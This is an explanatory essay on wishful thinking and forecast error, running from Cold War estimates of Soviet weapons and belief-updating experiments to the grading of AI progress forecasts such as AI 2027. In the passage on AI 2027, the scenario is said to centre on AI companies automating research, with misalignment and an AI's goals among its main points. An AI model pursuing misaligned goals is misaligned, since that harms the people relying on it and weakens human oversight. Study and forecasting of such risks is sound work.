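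American intelligence had few sources inside the Soviet Union and did not know how much the Soviets had learned from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had given the Soviets a detailed description of its design, and their first bomb was close to a copy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed they had little good uranium ore, but they obtained it from occupied Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia.

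Groves also had reasons to welcome a long American monopoly, having built the bomb and tried to buy up the world's uranium. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who were more accurate, also had an interest in their forecast. They argued in 1946 that a determined country could repeat the American work in about five years. Their essay appeared in a book calling for international control of atomic energy, and expecting a short monopoly strengthened the case for it. They got closer because they worked through the steps a country would have to repeat once it knew a bomb was possible.

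The missile gap was the opposite error, an overestimate. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. As late as June 1961, a national estimate put the number of launchers at 50 to 100. In September, after studying new satellite photographs, analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, since the Soviets probably had only about four in operation.

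American analysts knew what the Soviet missile could do, but for years they did not know how many the Soviets had built. American spy planes had photographed only part of Soviet territory before one was shot down in May 1960 and the flights stopped. The analysts instead estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the government wanted them. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged high figures by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In fact, his first intercontinental missile was so cumbersome that he built very few and waited for a better one.

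The US Air Force, which would receive many of the new American missiles, produced some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats used the supposed missile gap against the Republican administration in the 1960 election. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, believed that the Soviets had only a few missiles. They were nearly right, although their low estimate also served their interests. A reader who knew only each service's interests could have guessed whether its estimate would be high or low, but not which estimate was correct.

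After this embarrassment, American analysts underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy through much of the 1960s. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published a comparison of the forecasts with the results, and his criticism helped persuade officials to seek a second opinion. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, allowed a group of outside experts, who became known as Team B, to write their own assessments from the same secret material that the agency's analysts used.

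The best-known of their panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. Soviet weapons spending also grew much more slowly after 1976 than the panel's picture of a relentless build-up implied. The CIA's official estimates were also too high. In 1989 the agency reviewed them and found that for more than a decade they had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their nuclear forces.

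Satellite photographs showed how many missile silos and bombers the Soviets had, but not what they intended to do or would build next. The panel's organizers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did, and several members opposed arms-control agreements with Moscow. That made the panel useful for finding weaknesses in the CIA's reasoning, but it was a poor way to reach a balanced estimate because nobody assembled a comparable group to argue that the CIA's figures were too high.

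In one passage, the panel reasoned like Spee's witch-hunters. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a way to detect submarines without sound, and suggested that they might therefore have already deployed one without the Americans noticing. The lack of evidence could not make such a system more likely, though if the search was poor, it should have made it only slightly less likely.

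## Telling wishful thinking from other errors

A convenient estimate doesn't prove wishful thinking. The American Army and Navy's low estimates of Soviet missiles, for example, were convenient but nearly accurate. Showing that the company head underrates her rival because she wants to requires evidence that her wish changed her estimate. Some researchers have looked for asymmetric updating, which means revising a forecast more after good news than after equally informative bad news. Others have compared the forecasts of people who want different sides to win.

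### The belief-update experiment

Psychologists' evidence for asymmetric updating comes mostly from an experiment that Tali Sharot and two colleagues introduced in 2011. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, ran a version of it with 27 people and 80 misfortunes, such as cancer and car theft. Participants estimated the average person's risk of each misfortune and then their own. They then saw a figure for the average risk and estimated their own again. The figure was good news if it was lower than they had thought and bad news if it was higher. On average, participants moved their own estimates by 7.5 points after good news and 6.5 points after bad news.

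Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that gaps like this are a statistical artefact. People who follow Bayes' rule can produce them. Suppose two women each have good reason to think their odds of being burgled are half the average person's. One believes the average risk is 20% and the other 40%. Both then learn that it is 30%, which puts their own risk at 17.6%. The first woman's estimate of her own risk rises by 6.5 points and the second's falls by 7.4, so together they look slightly optimistic, although neither has made a mistake. The table adds people whose odds equal the average or are double it.

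| Own odds compared with the average | Move after bad news (expected 20%, learned 30%) | Move after good news (expected 40%, learned 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 11.1% → 17.6%, or 6.5 points | 25% → 17.6%, or 7.4 points |
| Equal | 20% → 30%, or 10 points | 40% → 30%, or 10 points |
| Double | 33.3% → 46.2%, or 12.8 points | 57.1% → 46.2%, or 11.0 points |

The original version of the experiment also did not ask people what they thought the average risk was. It counted the average they were given as bad news if that figure was higher than the participant's estimate of her own risk. The woman who put the average at 40% and herself at 25% would therefore be counted as receiving bad news when she learned that the average was 30%. She would correctly lower her own estimate to 17.6%, and the researchers would record that she had moved 7.4 points the wrong way. A few people like her would make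 a group of perfect reasoners look as if they ignored bad news.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that few trials are misclassified in this way. Two earlier studies had asked for both estimates, and the asymmetry remained when the researchers sorted the news correctly. Garrett and Sharot also objected to a simulation in which Shah and colleagues gave 93% of the simulated people lower odds than average. In Garrett and Sharot's own data, the ratio of a participant's odds to the average person's odds had a mean of 1.12, which suggests no such skew toward lower odds.

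The mean ratio of people's own odds to the average odds is a poor guide, however. If one person has half the average odds and another has double, their mean ratio is 1.25, even though they differ from the average by the same factor in opposite directions. In Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's data, the mean ratio was about 1.5, yet people put their own risk below the average 56% of the time.

A better test is to calculate how far each participant should have moved under Bayes' rule. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux did this from the participants' own estimates and found that the required move averaged 11.0 points on good news and 12.0 on bad news. Participants made about 68% of the required move on good news and 54% on bad news. In this experiment, the artefact would have produced the opposite result. Garrett and Sharot reanalysed an earlier experiment with 32 participants and also found that people departed further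 from Bayes' rule after bad news.

Wishful thinking is still not the only possible explanation. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux invented the average risks they showed participants, and the mean figure was 59% for bad news and 34% for good news. Participants might have given the bad news less weight because a risk of 59% was harder to believe than one of 34%.

### Pleasant events and neutral events

Shah and colleagues had also tried the experiment with pleasant events. They reasoned that if the design produces the asymmetry, the asymmetry should reverse for events people hope for. It did reverse, with participants revising their estimates more after bad news than after good news.

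Garrett and Sharot attributed the reversal to the events used, most of which were uncommon. Suppose the true average is 30% and participants guess at random between 0% and 100%. Those who guess too high are off by 35 points on average, and those who guess too low by 15. If everyone then moves halfway to the truth, the high guessers move down 17.5 points on average and the low guessers move up 7.5. The larger downward moves are responses to good news if the event is a burglary but to bad news if it is a promotion, so the same group looks optimistic about burglaries and pessimistic about promotions.

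Garrett and Sharot ran a thousand simulations like this with the frequencies Shah and colleagues used, and got the reversal every time. With frequencies centred on 50%, a significant difference appeared in only 5% of simulations, the rate expected by chance. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, calculated that for pleasant events, the figures Shah and colleagues showed people were 13.6 points away from their first estimates when the news was bad and 7.3 points away when it was good.

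This explains the reversal without assuming pessimism, but it also supports the critics' broader point, because the experiment made the simulated people look biased even though they had no wishes.

Garrett and Sharot then ran a balanced version. They asked 227 people which of 100 everyday things had happened to them in the past four weeks, and used the answers to choose 54 events with frequencies centred on 50%. Another 142 people estimated their chances of experiencing each event in the next four weeks, saw the real frequency and estimated again. They changed their estimates for unpleasant events by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad, and for pleasant events by 8.7 and 7.8. Marks and Baines also found optimistic updating when they gave 51 people some of Shah and colleagues' events with more balanced figures. Like earlier studies, Garrett and Sharot's excluded people with signs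 of depression, 56 of the 200 recruited, so its result may not apply to everyone.

The asymmetry should disappear for events that nobody cares about if a wish causes it. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Optimism where there is none*, using three preregistered studies with 300 people in total, and found an apparent bias for neutral events. Their results also varied across samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

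Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, objected that Burton and colleagues had again used mostly uncommon events. They ran a study of 100 people using 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, with frequencies centred on the middle of the scale. In their main analysis, people revised upwards and downwards by similar amounts. FORRT's replication record *Optimism where there is none* lists this as a failure to replicate, a verdict taken from the abstract.

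The full results are more mixed than the abstract. Garrett and Sharot analysed their data in five ways, and three showed a significant difference between upward and downward revisions. By their account, two of those differences went against Burton and colleagues' finding and one agreed with it. They also reanalysed Burton and colleagues' data, adding a fourth experiment left out of the original totals. Three of four measures then narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, with p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, and the other passed it easily. These results weaken the case for a bias about neutral events, but they are hardly evidence that there is none. Garrett and Sharot had not preregistered their study either.

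Both groups may be right about their own experiments. A study that asks mostly about uncommon events can produce a difference between responses to good and bad news even when participants aren't thinking wishfully, and a balanced design may avoid this. Burton and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to distrust unbalanced studies, but it does not explain why participants in Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's experiment fell further short of Bayes' rule after bad news than after good news.

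Researchers still disagree about how much of the bias is real. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, a recent modelling paper, treats it as an established fact and aims to reproduce it in simulated people. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds mainly that people revise too little, whatever the news. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's figures are consistent with that finding, since their participants revised about a third too little after good news and nearly half too little after bad. People probably discount bad news about their own risks somewhat more than good news, but the difference is smaller than their general reluctance to revise.

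### News about ability and money

Economists have avoided many of these problems by telling people exactly how reliable each piece of news is, so that Bayes' rule gives a single correct answer. David Eil and Justin Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, ranked students by intelligence and by physical attractiveness. The students estimated their own ranks, then learned whether they ranked above or below particular other students. After good news, they revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, their revisions were erratic and took little account of how strong the news was. Neither flaw appeared in a comparison task where nobody cared about the rank.

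In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2011), Mobius, Niederle and colleagues gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and then feedback that was sometimes wrong. The students gave positive feedback more weight than negative. When some of them later judged a robot's score from the same kind of feedback, the asymmetry shrank. They had less reason to hope that the robot's score was high.

Wishful thinking seems to depend less on money than on pride. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, used two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. Participants knew the chance that the computer had picked the mostly blue urn, saw balls drawn from the chosen urn, and revised their estimates after each draw. If the chance was 1 in 6, a blue ball should have raised it to 1 in 4. Some participants would earn a larger bonus if the urn was mostly blue, while others had the same amount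 at stake either way.

Barron could therefore compare people who had seen the same evidence and differed only in what they wanted to be true. He could also compare one person's responses to a blue ball and an equally informative red one. He made 45 such comparisons after the first draw and found no significant differences, although chance alone would produce about two on average. On average, his participants revised approximately as Bayes' rule requires, and he found no sizeable group of optimists among them.

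Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, used higher stakes and compared more kinds of events. His 326 students estimated the chances of four events: two dice rolls, a fact about past temperatures and a result on a quiz of maths and verbal skills. He randomly chose some students to receive $80 if a particular event had happened. Each student then received three signals about each event, each right two-thirds of the time. The students gave more weight to signals that an event had not happened than to signals that it had, whether or not they wanted it to happen.

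He found that the students' revisions were more lopsided for their own quiz scores than for someone else's, but about as lopsided for the dice as for their own scores. A researcher who had tested only the quiz would have attributed the pattern to self-regard, without seeing that it also appears when people think about dice.

Barron counted eleven economics papers, including his own, on whether people weigh good and bad news differently. In three, people gave more weight to good news, in three they gave more weight to bad news, and in five they did neither. Coutts, who wrote one of the papers that found more weight on bad news, saw the same pattern for neutral events, so his result is not evidence of a motive. Studies about money mostly did not find that people gave more weight to good news, while studies about people's own abilities had conflicting results. Barron could not explain the conflict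 by the size of the stakes, the form of the news or whether participants chose their own starting estimates.

In these experiments, the tendency to accept good news and resist bad news is best supported for personal risks, uncertain for ability and unlikely for small sums of money. They therefore don't support the common claim that the tendency is general. A rival's success affects both the company head's income and her pride, and nobody in these experiments had a career at stake, so she can't tell from them whether she discounts bad news about her rival.

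### Wanting one side to win

Someone can give good and bad news equal weight and still be a wishful thinker if she started from a hopeful estimate. The clearest evidence for desirability bias in contests comes from sport. Garrett and Sharot report that even Shah and colleagues, who have doubts about optimism, make an exception for sports fans.

In *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor asked fans of American football to predict games in every week of the 2008 National Football League season. The fans earned rewards for accuracy and could see how each game ended, but they still overrated their favourite teams, by as much after four months as after four weeks. By comparing people with different preferences and teams with different opponents, the researchers concluded that desire caused the optimism.

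The failure to learn is understandable. Suppose a fan gives his team a 65% chance in every game when the true figure is 50%. Over a season of 16 games, he expects about ten wins, and the team will win eight on average. But even if his 65% were correct, there would be a 16% chance of eight wins or fewer, so he can plausibly blame an eight-win season on bad luck. The company head will find it even harder to learn from results, because she will rarely make 16 comparable forecasts about one rival in a year.

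Fans might also predict a win for their team out of loyalty, without believing it. Simmons and Massey (2012) tested this in *Is Optimism Real?* by offering people either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of one game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest a game between teams they had no feelings about. Fans were much more likely than neutral people to pick the fans' team, even when offered $50.

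A $50 prize is a weaker incentive than it seems when a game is close. A fan who picks his favourite team when it has a 45% chance of winning gives up only $5 on average. But the optimism was also strong among people whose later answers suggested they believed their predictions, so most of it looks sincere. Some of it could still be competitor neglect, since fans usually know their own team's players much better than the opponent's.

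### Checking an estimate of a rival

Researchers isolate the effect of a wish in the laboratory by keeping the evidence the same and changing whose ability it concerns, who gains from the outcome, or whether the news is welcome. The company head can do something similar with her estimate of her rival, though she has much less control over the evidence.

A forecaster comparing her firm with a rival can begin by listing what she knows about both, such as their staff, money, recent releases and time spent on similar problems. She then swaps the names and estimates the chance that her own firm, in the rival's position, would catch up within a year. If she says 30%, but had given the rival 10%, something other than the listed facts accounts for the 20-point difference.

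The difference could come from hope, or from a promising prototype in her own laboratory that is not on the list. She should therefore write down any reason for the difference and ask whether the rival might have an equivalent.

Like Coutts's dice, a third firm that she neither owns nor fears could serve as a neutral comparison. If she would give that firm about 10% on the same facts, she is probably too generous to her own company. If she would give it about 30%, she is treating the rival as a special case.

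The swap works better on people who have not seen the original estimate, since she may remember her 10% and repeat it to be consistent. She could give ten colleagues the real description and ten others the swapped one, without telling either group that there are two versions. If individual answers typically vary by about 15 points, a 20-point difference between the groups would stand out, but a 5-point one could easily be chance. Finding no difference doesn't rule out wishful thinking, because hope may already have shaped the list, for instance if she left out the rival's best recent hires.

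She can also compare estimates from people with different stakes. Her staff want the rival to fail, its investors want it to succeed, and some customers don't care who wins. If all three groups see the same evidence, but her staff give the rival a 10% chance of success, the investors 35% and the customers 30%, the estimates vary with the groups' interests, and her staff's estimate is further from the customers' than the investors' is.

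Barron assigned the stakes in his experiment at random, but investors choose theirs. Some put money into the rival because they already thought it would succeed, so their higher estimates may have caused their stakes, rather than the reverse. Her staff may likewise have joined her firm because they thought it was stronger. New employees hired for unrelated reasons, or people who just moved between the two firms, would make a somewhat fairer comparison.

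A gap between the groups also doesn't show which group is right. The truth may not lie halfway between them, and the neutral customers may be neutral because they know little about the technology. Even if all three groups agree, they may all be unaware of the same secret project.

Rewards for accuracy can hide wishful thinking in this comparison. Barron points out that a cautious person with a stake in one outcome has a reason to shade her forecast towards the other, as insurance. An employee who would lose his job if the rival succeeded could overstate its chances, because the prize for a good forecast would then come when he most needed the money. Barron measured this distortion by asking participants to report probabilities they already knew, and corrected their other answers accordingly. A firm could do the same by asking its forecasters a few questions about dice rolls.

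The last check is whether the company head gave equal weight to good and bad news of equal strength. She has to measure strength by the likelihood ratio, not by how far her probability moved. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is fast. A report that is twice as probable if the rival is fast should raise that to 33%, and one that is twice as probable if the rival is slow should lower it to 11%. The two reports are equally strong, but the bad news justifies a move of 13 points and the good news a move of 9, so someone who compared points would think her pessimistic even if she had updated correctly.

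The error is easier to see in pairs of reports, one bad and one good, that should cancel out. After both, in either order, she should be back at 20%. Suppose she gives bad news half its proper weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of the factor she should use. The bad report then takes her to 26%, and the good one brings her down to 15%. After four such pairs she would be at 6%, despite having received no net evidence that the rival was slow. Each step would look reasonable at the time, so she would probably notice the drift only in a written record.

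The rival's success was much stronger evidence than the quiet year, so comparing the two would confuse a bias against bad news with people's general tendency to underreact to strong evidence, which Augenblick and colleagues measured. She should compare reports of similar strength, preferably with someone else rating that strength before either of them knows whether the report is good or bad news.

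If the pairs fail to cancel, she still won't know why. She already thinks the rival is slow, so evidence that it is fast is both surprising and unwelcome, and she may be discounting it only because it is surprising. She can check this by looking at forecasts where she expects an outcome she doesn't want, such as losing a lawsuit. If she also discounts good news about the lawsuit, she is probably just attached to her existing opinions. If she accepts it readily, wishful thinking becomes more likely.

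Even if she passes this check, her starting estimate may have been wishful. She could weigh every report correctly and still end up too low because she began too low. The swap is more likely to expose that error, especially if she tries it before any news arrives.

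## What happened when forecasts about AI failed

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI progress for years, and enough of those predictions have been wrong to show how people respond to a miss. Some forecasters also published what they believed afterwards, so readers can see how they revised their views.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the risk of catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They also answered smaller questions with earlier deadlines. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts.

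By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute graded them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarized the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures of AI.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
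| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the questions had been unrelated, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, a strong reason to prefer the experts on AI. But all four results came largely from the same improvement in language models, so together they are much weaker evidence.

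Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were more accurate.

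Wishful thinking could produce this pattern if the participants hoped for clean energy and feared powerful AI, but nobody asked them which outcomes they wanted. They may simply have expected most technologies to improve at a moderate speed, and so underestimated one that moved quickly and overestimated two that hardly moved.

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. These comparisons cover all the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so they don't show that a trend line would have predicted the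 Olympiad result. But they do suggest that forecasters should have a definite reason for departing from a trend.

A later forecast based on a trend may have been about right, though people dispute the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* found that the best AI model trailed superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points and that models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. Extending that trend in a straight line gave parity in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute has since announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that models have probably caught up. But it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim in *Not So Fast*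 and reports that models have not matched superforecasters in its own work, though its sample is small.

The 2022 tournament shows how participants responded to an earlier miss on AI, but not how they responded to the misses in their own tournament forecasts, because they stopped revising on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2022, while the tournament was running, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Participants had three more months to take this into account, but both groups still gave low probabilities to the scores that models later reached on the same two tests.

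Lifland's own revision is in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). After the miss, he raised his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from somewhat over 10% to about 20%. A rise from 10% to 20% would mean he treated the miss as 2.25 times as probable if such AI was coming by 2036 than if it was not. He also moved his median date from 2060 to 2050. By January 2024 his median was 2038, so by his own later standards the first revision was in the right direction but too small.

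### A panel that can revise

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is an 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture is a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average forecasts of those who answered both times.

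| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half the gap between the two groups. They may have learned from 2022, when they underestimated AI by more than the experts did, or they may have moved because they had read the experts' published forecasts.

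These figures don't show whether the revisions were large enough. The outcome won't be known until 2040. Tetlock had asked his experts how probable various developments were under different views, but the institute did not ask its panelists to do the same for AI in 2025. Without those estimates, nobody can calculate how much the panelists should have changed their forecasts.

Suppose an expert considers two possibilities: AI's effect in 2040 will average either 7.5 or 9. If she forecasts 7.86, she gives the second possibility a probability of 24%. If she forecasts 8.06 nine months later, she gives it 37%, which means she treated the news from those months as 1.9 times as likely under the second possibility as under the first. She should have raised her forecast more if she had expected slow progress in those months and saw fast progress, but hardly at all if she had expected fast progress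 all along.

Questions with earlier deadlines are more informative. The panel also forecast results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by the time a human expert would need for them. In late April 2026 the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

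Within 18 days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours implied that task length would double about every seven months. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours gives about 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The panel's medians now look low, but even a calibrated median is too low half the time, so this question alone isn't enough to establish that the panel is miscalibrated.

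A similar miss occurred a few months earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so the total solved by any AI rose only from three to five. The forecast was still far too low, but a difference of a few problems is weak evidence for a large revision.

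### Misses in both directions

People who expect rapid AI progress also make wrong forecasts, and sometimes they predict too little. Around the start of 2025, 421 forecasters predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives some of their median forecasts from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

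| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

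Forecasters underestimated revenue for at least two reasons. The survey put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion a year, but its figure for OpenAI was several months old and the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters who predicted tripling can fairly blame the old figure for about $5 billion of their error, but the remaining $11 billion came from underestimating growth.

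Epoch AI's author concludes that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their minds much over SWE-bench, since the overestimate might be chance, but that the revenue figures may mean AI matters even more than people thought. Treating the two misses differently is defensible, because the SWE-bench miss was 7 percentage points and the revenue miss was a factor of two. Someone who already expects rapid progress should still ask whether he would have called a 7-point underestimate chance.

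The best-known forecast that predicted faster AI progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, in stages, how AI companies might automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The forecasters compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace.

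| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over other companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among top US companies |

The 65% depends partly on the averaging method. Averaging across categories such as revenue and benchmarks gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The graders sensibly didn't want computing power to count for almost half of the grade. But someone who picks the method after seeing the results can usually find a sensible reason for more than one answer.

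The forecasters' prediction about the length of coding tasks that AI could do received two grades. The length had grown at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error. The lower grade is the right one for judging the forecasters' care, because readers saw the published graph, but the higher one is more useful for deciding what to believe about AI.

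The AI Futures Project also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, partly because it overestimated how much AI was already doing so when it wrote the scenario. METR later ran an experiment in which open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had thought it was at the start of the year.

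A scenario is also hard to grade because its authors don't expect all of it to happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his coauthors had tried to describe what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement. They had to fill in other details that they considered individually improbable, such as an AI's exact goals. Getting one of those details wrong should hardly count against them. But to grade the scenario fairly, readers need to know in advance which details are filler, because otherwise any failed prediction could be excused as filler afterwards.

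### How the scenario's authors changed their minds

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had postponed their predictions by years, but the reports compared two different statistics. The authors had considered 2027 the most likely year for certain milestones, while the later dates were medians or came from a model set to median values. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 16% and 2029 14%, and spreads the rest over later years, her most likely year is 2027 and her median is the end of 2029. A reporter who learned the first date in April and the second the following January would announce a delay even if the forecaster had not changed her mind.

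The authors had revised their forecasts, but by less than the headlines suggested. The table shows the dates by which each man thought there was a 50% chance that an AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
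| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Forecasts normally move somewhat later when the event hasn't happened. Someone who gives AI the same chance of arriving every year will always have a median the same number of years away, so the median date will move a year later every year. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026, which is more than the passage of time explains. He attributed the first change in that period mainly to Lifland's argument about how much work remained between doing well on benchmarks and automating real jobs.

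In April 2026 both men shifted their forecasts towards earlier dates again, after seeing new results from METR and revising their estimates of how fast task lengths were doubling. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new data already included that model's measured task length. If the same performance impressed him and raised the measured trend, he may have counted some of the evidence twice.

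By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and their expected dates had become slightly earlier again. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February they had graded their prediction about this speed-up as behind schedule.

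The forecasters now all expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Moving the median forecast from 2027 to 2030 and back looks like the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in tournament forecasters. Their test can't confirm or rule this out, because it requires probabilities rather than median dates. But each revision came with published reasons, so a critic can dispute the specific assumption that changed.

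The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many people who revised their forecasts after METR's estimate should have done so earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. His argument fairly applies the rule that today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make later. Someone who was 90% sure that the companies were telling the truth should have revised very little when METR agreed with them, but someone who was only 50% sure had good reason to revise a lot, since the companies have an interest in seeming to progress quickly. Zvi worries that some people have now gone too far. He puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and wants plans that would still work if it came later.

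### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 many Americans discovered that they had underestimated DeepSeek, a rival company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. That month it released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering). R1 matched the performance of o1, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, and said that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost only about $6 million.

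According to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*, many researchers had believed that China could not keep up because it lacked advanced chips, top talent and computing power. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had thought censorship made Chinese language models unlikely to approach ChatGPT's level. After DeepSeek released R1, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes a newsletter about Chinese AI, said that he and many others "got this wrong" (Gordon, 2025, *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*).

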